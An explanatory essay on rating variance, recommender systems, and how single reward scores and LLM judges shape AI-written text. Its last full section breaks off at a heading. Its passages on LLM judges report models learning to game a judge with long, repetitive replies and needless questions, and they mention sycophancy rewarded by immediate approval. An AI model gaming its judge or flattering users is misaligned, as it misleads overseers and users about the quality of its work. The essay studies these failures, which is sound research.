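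Canonical and difficult novels divide Goodreads readers more than other novels do, and a middling average can hide this disagreement. Aarhus University reports on a study of about 2,000 books with mediocre ratings. About 30% of them counted as important by other criteria, such as being classics or being taught. Some readers gave these books top marks, while others were critical.

Among the 809,297 titles in a larger dataset that Bizzoni and colleagues used, books with higher average ratings tended to have less varied ratings (rank correlation −0.77). This is partly arithmetic, since a book can't average nearly five stars if many people dislike it. Pombo and colleagues therefore matched the averages before comparing the spread of ratings.

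The 5% share is an average over very different books. A common score may be adequate for recommending a novel that nearly everyone finds pleasant, but a personal score is more useful for one that half its readers love and half abandon, if the system can predict which half a reader will be in.

### An experiment with assigned stories

Several of the study's findings hold despite these objections. Among published books that people choose for themselves, one reader's star rating is almost no help in predicting whether another reader will enjoy the book. The prediction is no better when the two readers share a favourite genre, and only slightly better when the reviewer has long experience. People browsing Goodreads are also choosing published books for themselves, so self-selection gives them no reason to trust a single reviewer. But the study does not measure private taste, and it can't show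 how much books would differ if neither publishers nor readers had chosen them first.

A better experiment would assign texts to readers at random and collect two ratings of each. Adding an occasion k to the rating model gives

r_uik = m + a_u + b_i + t_ui + e_uik

and the second occasion makes it possible to separate t_ui from e_uik. The texts should include unedited manuscripts as well as published work, and some readers should choose their own texts so that researchers can compare them with readers who had no choice. Each text would need enough readers to show whether it divides them. The researchers would also have to record who gave up halfway, or self-selection would return by another route.

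Novels are a poor fit for this design because few people will read an assigned one twice. If they rate it again without rereading it, they might only repeat the rating they remember, which would make private taste look more stable than it is. This seems to be a minor problem with pictures, since *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimated that memory contributes little to repeated beauty ratings. For fiction, short stories and a gap of several months would be safer, although readers who already know a story's twist will still read it differently the second time.

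If bi₁ stayed near 0.9 for randomly assigned stories, including the unedited ones, that would support extreme perspectivism in a way that the Goodreads shares cannot. If it dropped to around 0.5, as with faces, much of the apparent lack of shared taste in books would come from publishers choosing what to publish and readers choosing what to read before anyone rates a book.

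## How well one reader's taste can be predicted

Private taste in books may be several times stronger than shared taste, but a designer can use it only if a system can predict it for books the reader hasn't opened. Even a settled taste can be hard to predict, because someone might love four novels for a reason that neither the books' genres nor other people's ratings would reveal. The Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, gives some idea of how well a system can predict taste when it has plenty of data.

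### Learning taste from other people's ratings

Koren and colleagues distinguish two ways to predict private taste. Content filtering starts from a description of each item. For the internet radio service Pandora, for example, trained analysts score songs on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering looks for patterns in people's past behaviour, such as their ratings, and ignores the content. Matrix factorisation, the main method in the Netflix Prize, is a form of collaborative filtering.

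It gives every film a short list of numbers, called factors, and gives every user a matching list. A film's numbers stand for how much of each property it has, and a user's numbers for how much that user likes each property. With two factors, the predicted private taste of user u for film i is

t_ui = p_u1 × q_i1 + p_u2 × q_i2

where p holds the user's numbers and q the film's. Real systems often use 20 to 100 factors, but two are enough to reproduce the invented private tastes of Joe and Maria. Call the first factor romance and the second dread.

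| | Romance | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Horror film | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Joe | −0.56 | 0.32 |
| Maria | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Joe's private taste for the horror film is (−0.56 × −0.5) + (0.32 × 1.0) = 0.60, and for *Titanic* it is −0.56 + 0.16 = −0.40. Adding the overall mean, his leniency and each film's shared taste gives the same predictions as before, 3.8 for the horror film and 3.5 for *Titanic*.

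The system has to learn these numbers. It starts with arbitrary ones and goes through the known ratings, correcting itself after each. Suppose Joe gives the horror film 5 stars. The prediction was 3.8, so the error is 1.2. The system multiplies this error by a small step size, say 0.1, and by the film's numbers, and adds the results to Joe's. His romance number moves from −0.56 to −0.62 and his dread number from 0.32 to 0.44. His predicted private taste for the film rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and predictions for similar films rise too. The system adjusts the film's numbers in the same way, using Joe's. After many passes through the data, it approaches the numbers that minimise

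Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all learned numbers)

The second term is a penalty that keeps every number close to zero unless the ratings justify a larger one. Without it, the system would treat chance patterns in a few ratings as evidence of taste.

The factors have no labels, but people can sometimes interpret them. When Koren and colleagues plotted Netflix films on the first two factors, one ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

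A personal score of this kind is based largely on information from strangers. Rosenbusch and Korthals advise recommenders to discard individual readers' scores completely. That is reasonable if it means not passing on one stranger's verdict as a recommendation, but matrix factorisation needs those scores. It can find only tastes that leave a pattern in many people's ratings. If Joe loves films shot in his home town and nobody else cares about the place, the method will miss that preference. It therefore lies somewhere between mild and extreme perspectivism, since it describes each user separately but only along dimensions that matter to many users.

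### What the Netflix Prize achieved

Netflix released more than 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers, an average of about 200 each. Contestants predicted ratings that Netflix had held back, and whoever had the lowest root mean squared error won. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

According to one summary of the Netflix Prize, the ratings had a total variance of 1.276. User biases (how leniently each person rates) and film biases (shared taste) explained about 33% of it, personalisation explained another 10%, and 57% remained unexplained. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) lists prediction errors that can be used to check these figures, because squaring a predictor's error gives the variance it leaves unexplained.

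| Predictor | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Biases that change over time | 0.9555 | 28% |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own recommender | 0.9514 | 29% |
| Biases, plus the number of ratings the user gave that day | 0.9278 | 33% |
| Best single factor model | 0.8762 | 40% |
| Blend of 454 predictors | 0.8603 | 42% |

The best predictor without personalisation explains 33%. The blend adds a little over 9 points and leaves 58% unexplained. The winning entry combined this blend with others, which probably accounts for the last percentage point.

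Since leniency doesn't affect how anyone ranks films, only film bias can help people choose one. Koren does not report how much of the 33% film bias accounts for.

Some of the film bias may also reflect which films people bother to rate. The rise from 28% to 33% came from counting how many ratings a user gave on the same day. Koren suspects that people who rate many films in one sitting do so long after watching them, when they remember some films only if they loved them and others only if they hated them. He recommends removing this effect as noise before making recommendations. Most of its benefit disappeared once a model included private taste. When personalisation was added directly to the simpler biases, it explained between 13% and 14% of the variance, so the usual figure of 10% depends partly on the order in which the effects are counted.

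The table also shows why a low error is weak evidence of good recommendations. The best bias-only predictor had a lower error than Cinematch, yet it would give every user much the same ranking.

Ten per cent may sound like little, but it is a lot compared with what an average offers. In the Goodreads data, books accounted for 3.53% of the variance, and everything except leniency accounted for 69.72%. If a book recommender could predict another 10% of the total, its scores would correlate with a reader's leniency-corrected ratings at

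√[(3.53 + 10) / 69.72] ≈ 0.44

A perfect average reaches only 0.225. The expected gain from choosing a book in the top 1% of the list would roughly double, from 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations. The 10% in this estimate comes from film ratings by customers with about 200 ratings each, whereas the Goodreads study had about eight per reader.

### The limit set by inconsistency

The unexplained 57% consists of noise and of private taste that the models failed to learn. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, treat each rating as the user's expected rating for an item plus a random error. A perfect recommender would know every expected rating and would still miss by the random error. The lowest error it could achieve is therefore

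√(average variance of a user's repeated ratings of the same item)

Researchers call this limit the magic barrier. To estimate it, Said and Bellogín used a study in which 306 users of the film site Moviepilot gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had already rated.

If people's first and second ratings of the same items correlate at r, and the noise in each rating is independent, no predictor can explain more than a share r of the variance in single ratings. For the jokes that people rated twice, r was 0.49, so even a perfect predictor would leave about half of the variance unexplained. For the abstract artworks, r was 0.71.

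*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) found that when people rated the same films more than once, their ratings typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison. Each difference contains the noise of two ratings, so the noise variance of one rating is half the squared difference, or 0.16 to 0.33. If Netflix customers were equally inconsistent, noise made up 12% to 26% of the variance in their ratings, which was 1.276. The models of 2009 would then have missed stable taste that accounted for 31% to 45% of the variance.

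Netflix customers may have been less consistent than that. Members of a household could rate films from one account, and Koren found that the ratings a customer gave on a single day tended to cluster around one value. But for noise to account for the whole 57%, two ratings of the same film from the same account would typically have to differ by about 1.2 stars.

Near the limit, even excellent recommenders become hard to tell apart. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) shows that this happens when people's answers vary from one trial to the next, and that a recommender exactly at the limit can still come last in a particular trial.

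Some people are much easier to predict than others. Said and Bellogín called users coherent if they gave similar ratings to films of the same kind, and more coherent users tended to be less noisy (the strongest correlation was −0.43). The prediction error was as low as 11.8 on a scale of 100 for the most coherent tenth of Moviepilot users, compared with 28.6 in a run with all users. However, a person who gives every film four stars also counts as perfectly coherent, and their ratings are easy to predict but don't show which films they prefer.

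### Starting from the average

A factor model has no information about a new user's taste, because the user hasn't rated anything yet. With only a few ratings, the model's estimate could easily reflect a good mood rather than a preference. Recommender designers deal with this by shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate towards zero when there is little evidence for it.

Koren describes a simple method that adds up how far a film's ratings lie above or below the overall mean, then divides by the number of ratings plus 25. If a film's ratings average one star above the mean, the method estimates its effect as 5/(5 + 25), or about 0.17 stars, with five ratings and about 0.95 stars with 500. For user bias, a user's tendency to rate high or low, the method adds 10 instead of 25. The formula for the reliability of a book's average, n/(n + 18.75), has the same form as n/(n + 25), where n is the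 number of ratings. Ideally, the added constant is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the quantity being estimated.

The same arithmetic works for private taste. Imagine a newcomer who rates horror films one star higher, on average, than leniency and shared taste would predict. With a constant of 10, the estimated liking for horror after n such films is

1 × n / (n + 10)

This comes to 0.17 stars after two films, 0.5 after ten and 0.8 after forty. In the earlier example, shared taste put *Titanic* 0.7 stars ahead of the horror film. If the system knows nothing else about the newcomer, it should recommend *Titanic* first until they have rated 24 horror films. Some newcomers who loved horror from the start will get worse recommendations in the meantime. But many others who rated two horror films highly just happened to like those two, and the system can't yet tell them from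 the horror fans.

When a reader has given no ratings, their personal ranking is the average ranking. An extreme perspectivist can accept this without conceding that the average measures quality, because here it is used to predict one person's taste. It is harder to reconcile with the advice that recommenders can largely discard general ratings, because the average would still largely determine the ranking for a reader who has given eight ratings.

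A system can shorten the wait by using other information, such as a newcomer's browsing history or age. It can also ask questions, though new users may not know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help users construct preferences, not just elicit existing ones, and one of its tasks is to find a user a book in the Goodreads catalogue. A preference formed during such a conversation depends partly on the agent, so predicting it correctly is less impressive than predicting one the user already had.

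### Language models and individual judgements

Language models can use evidence that matrix factorisation ignores, such as what people wrote about the books they rated. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight models five of a person's past ratings of films, books or recipes and asked them to predict another. Adding the person's written reviews improved the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for every model in all three domains. Reviews of particular items helped more than general statements such as "I like complex plots".

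OpenAI's o3 model predicted film ratings with a lower error than matrix factorisation. The comparison favoured o3, because the researchers trained the factor model only on the few past ratings in their test set. On book ratings, the language models did worse than a formula that always predicted the reader's own average. Most of the book ratings were at or near the top of the scale, so a high guess was usually about right.

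But a reader's own average rating can't rank books, so comparing language models with that average doesn't show whether the models can. The correlations don't show this either, because Ryu and Yanaka predicted one rating per test case and compared the results across cases. A model could therefore score well by recognising which reviewers were generous.

Individual differences in how people read a text are partly predictable, at least from thousands of examples per person. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) predicted how 23 people labelled the moral content of tweets, with more than 5,000 tweets per person on average. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed labels and false alarms. A model that ignored who was labelling scored 62.6. Adding each person's general tendency to use certain labels raised the score to 66.8. When the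 model could also learn which features of a tweet mattered to each person, it scored 72.8.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted individual people's ratings in 46 English datasets, covering subjects such as hate speech, politeness and humour. The more a person disagreed with others, the worse the predictions were. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale. On a five-star scale, that is an increase of 0.4, about a third of the variance of the Netflix ratings.

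This is awkward for extreme perspectivism because personal scores matter most to people with unusual tastes, whom the algorithms predict worst. A person with typical tastes loses little by following the average. Some of the dissenters may have been careless, since a careless person will also tend to disagree with others. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not separate stable disagreement from noise.

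Lowmanstone and colleagues also expected better predictions for people who had supplied more ratings, but found no significant effect. The study compared different people and did not test what happens when the same person supplies more data, so the result doesn't contradict the arithmetic of shrinkage.

The evidence on creative writing is promising but thin. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each reader of a set of stories and examined which features of the text predicted that reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters related to their expertise, though the classifiers had no information about it. General audiences were mostly in one cluster, while literature students were divided between the two. This somewhat supports mild perspectivism, because a new reader's cluster could be a better starting point for predicting their taste than the average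 of all readers.

Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, trained small models to imitate individual experts. Three experts had judged each of 48 stories on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was free of clichés. The models' predictions correlated with the experts' verdicts at 0.52 to 0.61, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5, which saw only one example of an expert's judgements. The method's central score depends on the expert's written explanation of the verdict, and it is unclear from the paper whether the model has that explanation during testing. If it does, it already has much of the answer it is supposed to predict.

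Personal reward models, which score AI outputs for one user, have so far had mixed results. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had a language model write two answers to each question, one that met a particular user's criteria and one that deliberately ignored them. Each reward model then had to pick the better answer for that user, which guessing would get right half the time. The best model was right 75.94% of the time. Models built for personalisation were right between 49% and 68% of the time.

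But the main test gave the general-purpose models no information about the user except the question. Their success must therefore come from criteria that many people share, or from differences in general quality. Human raters also found the answers that ignored the user's criteria slightly less helpful. The personalised models were at a disadvantage because the dataset contains only one question per user, and several of these methods normally learn from more. Ma and colleagues show that a good general scorer often misses what a particular person wanted, but their benchmark is a weaker test of how well a model could learn a person's preferences from a long history.

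### Which of a reader's verdicts to predict

*QD-Rec* (2026) presents a recommender that puts extreme perspectivism into practice. On Goodreads data, it defines a book's quality for a reader as the star rating that reader gave it. This settles whose opinion counts, but one reader can have several opinions of the same book. Someone may click on a celebrity memoir immediately, give it four stars after finishing it, and a year later wish they had spent the week on something else. A system trained to predict the click would recommend more memoirs, unlike one trained to predict the later judgement.

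Most platforms rank by clicks and replies because these are plentiful. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), the Twitter audit that Li and Gao cite, tested how well this serves users. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

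Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The algorithm's choices also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Yet in Twitter's internal randomised tests, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform. It was apparently good at predicting what would hold users' attention, which was only loosely related to what they said they wanted.

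Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated highest out of about twenty. These timelines contained less anger and less partisan content. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference can therefore give people a more comfortable view of politics without making that view fairer. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, much of this problem disappeared. The results could also differ on a real platform, which would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

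Milli and colleagues cite a longer field experiment on Facebook and Instagram, published by Guess and colleagues in 2023. It found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect, over periods of up to three months, on how users felt about the opposing political side. The Twitter users' momentary reactions may therefore fade, although an experiment on some of a platform's users can't show how its algorithm changes what everybody else posts.

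Neither experiment measured the later, considered judgement. The Twitter users answered straight after reading each tweet. Later judgements are harder to collect, and a platform that waits for people to volunteer them may hear mainly about what they remember, as Koren suspected with films. Some researchers use return visits as a substitute, on the theory that people come back to things that were worth their time, though people also return out of habit.

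Whether to use a reader's immediate rating or a later judgement depends on what the system is for. An immediate rating may be good enough for a joke, but a long novel or a course of study should be judged afterwards. For a chatbot, using immediate approval also rewards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The Twitter algorithm had the wrong target even though it scored tweets separately for every user. It predicted behaviour well enough to keep people on the site, but users judged the political tweets it chose to be worse than those they saw when the newest tweets came first.

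## What a single score does to AI-written text

Because training against a reward model changes what a language model writes, a flawed score can keep good texts from being written. If the score undervalues funny stories, the model will write fewer of them, and readers who would have loved one may never get one.

### Three drafts for two groups of readers

Suppose a model can write a ghost story in three ways. Half of its readers like to be scared, the other half like to laugh, and all of them rate each version out of 10.

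| Draft | Readers who like to be scared | Readers who like to laugh | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Frightening | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Funny | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

Every reader rates the gentle draft 6, which gives it the best average even though it is nobody's favourite. A system that maximises the average rating therefore gives everyone that draft. Matching drafts to each reader's taste would instead give half of them the frightening draft and half the funny one, and every reader would rate their draft 9.

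The personal system doesn't have to be very accurate to do better. If it guesses a reader's group correctly with probability q, the expected rating is 9q + 2(1 − q), which is above the gentle draft's 6 once q exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. The gentle draft is the better choice below that threshold, and also for a newspaper that can print only one story.

### From comparisons to a Borda count

A standard reward model learns from pairwise choices, not from ratings like these. Training starts with arbitrary scores. For each choice, it calculates the probability P, based on the current scores, that the labeller would pick the response they picked. It then raises that response's score and lowers the other's, both in proportion to 1 − P, so the scores change more when the choice was less expected. Over many passes, this minimises the sum of −ln P across all the choices.

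In the simplest case, every response has its own score and the model trains on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. Training stops changing the scores when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the final scores rank responses by how often they win.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this still holds when the choices depend on something the reward model isn't given, such as who is judging. They pointed out that ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

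*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. With 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue, because nobody ranks red last.

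The Borda count uses the order of each person's preferences but not their strength. Each of the three ghost stories beats each of the others with exactly half of the readers, so a standard reward model gives them all the same score. Now add a clumsy draft that everyone rates 3. All readers prefer the gentle draft to it, but only half prefer the frightening draft and only half prefer the funny one. The fitted scores become:

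| Draft | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 67% | 0.53 |
| Frightening | 50% | 0 |
| Funny | 50% | 0 |
| Clumsy | 33% | −0.53 |

Adding a fourth draft that is nobody's favourite has put the gentle draft first. The scores also imply that 63% of readers prefer the gentle draft to the frightening one, but only half do. If the fourth draft is instead a slightly worse copy of the frightening one, the original frightening draft comes first, because everyone prefers it to its copy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this sensitivity to near-copies matters for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

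Training can turn a small lead in the scores into near-total dominance. The usual method rewards high scores but penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model originally writes each of the four drafts, including the clumsy one, a quarter of the time. With β = 1 it writes the gentle draft 40% of the time, and with β = 10, 99% of the time. By then a personal score has almost nothing left to choose from.

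### Blandness and lost information

According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism of the Borda count is that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. It does not always do so. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case where the Borda count rejects a compromise with the highest total value, because the compromise never comes first on any single question.

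Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified a condition under which the ranking matches a ranking by average value. Roughly, people's disagreements have to follow the same pattern for every response. The ghost stories do not meet this condition because readers agree about the gentle draft but disagree about the frightening and funny ones.

Ignoring how strongly people prefer one thing to another can do worse than make fiction dull. In another of their examples, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it, but training on pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

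Many developers discard even more information by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous choice. Real reward models also have to score every text with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees on which is better.

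Collecting more comparisons from each person would solve part of the problem. If each person makes only one comparison, a population split evenly between two strong preferences looks the same as one that doesn't care. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under mild assumptions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Its predictions could show that the frightening draft divides readers and the gentle one doesn't. But a cautious developer might then penalise divisive drafts, which would favour the gentle draft again. To give every reader a draft they would rate 9, the system also needs information about which kind of reader it is writing for.

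### Creative writing without obvious mistakes

A reward model could be good at spotting errors and still be poor at judging how enjoyable a story is. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the open research community M-A-P, tests this with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, in 51 categories ranging from poems to product reviews. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

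Eleven trained annotators then scored responses from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

The researchers tested 21 models on choosing the better response, which guessing would get right half the time.

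| Type of model | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only output a score | 4 | 52.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | 64.6% |
| General language models asked to choose | 14 | 53.9% |

Reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks of RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and following instructions. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so removing obvious mistakes may not explain the whole drop to 52.7%. Still, standard reward models were barely better than chance at recognising what the annotators considered creative. Training a model on such scores would do little to make it more creative and could reward irrelevant habits.

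The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives an accuracy of 81.8% for reward models that reason first. That figure is the best model's result in English, while the 64.6% in the table averages all three models across both languages. Reasoning first did not reliably help general language models either, since OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1% in English. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

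There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Two of the four score-only models have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error. Accuracy varied widely by genre, and one model got just 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs right, but poetry is a single category of 20 to 40 pairs. The preferred and rejected responses were only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred ones averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790.

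One model scored 81.8%, so the annotators' preferences followed a pattern that a model can learn, and the benchmark does not show that taste in writing is purely personal. But the annotators trained for eight hours with a common scoring guide and discussed their disagreements, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear majority. The benchmark therefore tests how well models predict shared taste, and most of them did badly even at that.

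### Twenty-five ratings for each response

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) kept the disagreements between raters. It used 50 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as asking for a slogan, with 15 responses to each. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses per request, giving another 12,500 judgements. Raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

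Scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges correlated less well with the average of these human ratings when raters disagreed strongly or when the responses were of similar quality. A single score therefore seems least reliable, even as a measure of average opinion, where differences in taste matter most.

Noise in the average ratings explains part of this drop. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 25 ratings typically differs from the true average by about 0.2. Among responses whose true averages also differ by only about 0.2, half of the variation in the observed averages is noise, and even a score that matched the true averages perfectly would correlate with the observed ones at only 0.71. More disagreement among raters makes the averages noisier. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores only with averages, so their result doesn't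 show how well a personal score would have predicted individual ratings.

### Time as a river

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that language models have become alike. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the 1,250 responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

They also measured similarity across 100 requests by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two responses with the same meaning should score close to 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses paired at random from across all the requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

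In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and re-analysed responses from 43 of the original models. They grouped the new responses using three methods, all of which produced more than two clusters for every topic. Responses about time were also among the least varied, so that topic made the models look more alike than most of the others would have. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot.

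Random pairs were also too weak a comparison. They can be as unrelated as a slogan for a phone case and an answer about oxygen, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, which used a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of model responses scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same question, but model responses still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

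The river metaphor also remained common, appearing in 80.5% of the new responses about time and 90.2% of those from the original models. The weaver metaphor appeared in only 13.6% of the new responses and 3.3% of the original ones. The responses had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study measured how often people today would do so. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models. Without human answers for comparison, no one can say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

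Jiang and colleagues emphasised changes to training as a remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone helps, for example by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The strongest prompts reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be assigned to a single idea. But more responses could not be classified, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

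Neither study shows that reward models made the river dominant. Its dominance could come from the text that models learned from first. But some evidence suggests that training on preferences reduces variety. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and others that found less diverse output after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after training on example answers alone.

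Whatever the cause, low variety limits how much personal scores can help. If a model uses the river 90% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that ten independent drafts will all use it. In that case, a reader who is tired of rivers has no alternative, however well the system predicts their taste.

### Pleasing an automated judge

Human judgements of stories are slow and expensive, and creative writing has no correct answers to check against, so developers often use a language model as the judge, as *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes for storytelling training. According to *What is Good?* (2026), these judges are biased by the order in which they see texts, and they tend to favour longer texts and texts they wrote themselves.

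Models that score writing can also mistake nonsense for good prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) covers an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with a plain passage about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He made it steadily stranger by adding technical jargon, references to the body and film noir atmosphere, and asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate its literary quality out of 10. The models gave high marks to near-gibberish such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", even with reasoning switched on.

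After Heilig published an earlier version of the experiment, GPT began to label some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. Such a fix would leave the model's underlying preferences unchanged. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from models. Readers have also praised obscure writing, but a reward model applies the same weakness to every draft it scores, and training then builds that weakness into another model's writing.

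Heilig wrote the nonsense himself, so his experiment shows that a judge can be exploited, but not that a model has learned to exploit it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) documents models learning to do so, though in conversation rather than fiction. The researchers trained models to continue dialogues realistically, with a small language model as the judge. The models began to write very long replies, repeat what the other speaker had just said, ask needless questions and offer several possible lines in brackets. When the researchers added filters and a length-based reward, the models developed other tricks.

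The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers had not used in training because of its cost. A better judge therefore offers some protection. But Claude only assessed text that had been optimized to score well with a different judge, and training directly against Claude might have exposed its own weaknesses.

A judge can also pick the right text for poor reasons, which makes its weaknesses hard to notice. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two sets of short advertisements for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred the second set, partly because the first never named the game and exceeded the 100-character limit. Both o3 and o3-mini also chose the second set, but o3 found three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini found none and praised the emojis. If an advertiser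 trained a model on o3-mini's judgments, the model could learn to add emojis and still omit the product's name.

### What a common score does well

A common score needs fewer comparisons than separate scores for each user, because one set can serve everyone, including users whose tastes the developer knows nothing about. It also makes it easier to check whether a new version of a model writes better than the last one.

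A single score is best at catching obvious faults. Rosenbusch and Korthals limited their advice to books that had already passed an editor, which a model's first drafts have not. The 15% of responses that WritingPreferenceBench screened out had faults that hardly any reader would want, so a personal score isn't needed to reject them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pooled preferences have worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

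A common score can also capture some shared taste in style. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a language model scored the novelty of texts, and experts were more likely to prefer texts with higher scores. Scores for how well the wording suited its context predicted the preferences of a wider crowd but not those of experts. This gives some support to mild perspectivism, because a single score would suit one group better than the other.

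Judges can improve too. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to match people's reasons as well as their choices, and gave it no credit for making the right choice for the wrong reasons. Using it to train a language model improved creative writing results by 7% on the Arena Hard v2 benchmark. That benchmark also relies on an AI judge, so the gain doesn't prove that human readers would notice a difference.

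These strengths are a better reason to use a common score to reject bad drafts than to train a model towards the highest score. In the ghost-story example, the reward model correctly ranked the clumsy draft last. A developer who discards every draft that scores below −0.25 loses only that one and keeps the gentle, frightening and funny ones. A personal score can then be used to pick a draft for each reader that they would rate 9. This would hardly be possible after training with β = 10 had made 99% of the drafts gentle.

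## Factual outputs and the gap between approval and accuracy

Readers are seldom wrong about whether they enjoyed a novel, so a rating is good evidence of how good the book is for the person who rated it. A patient's approval of a medical answer is much weaker evidence of the answer's quality, because the patient can find it clear and reassuring without being able to tell whether the dose in it is safe. Rosenbusch and Korthals's conclusion is about enjoyment, and their reasons for predicting each person's reaction don't carry over to outputs that can be false.

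### Non-fiction on Goodreads

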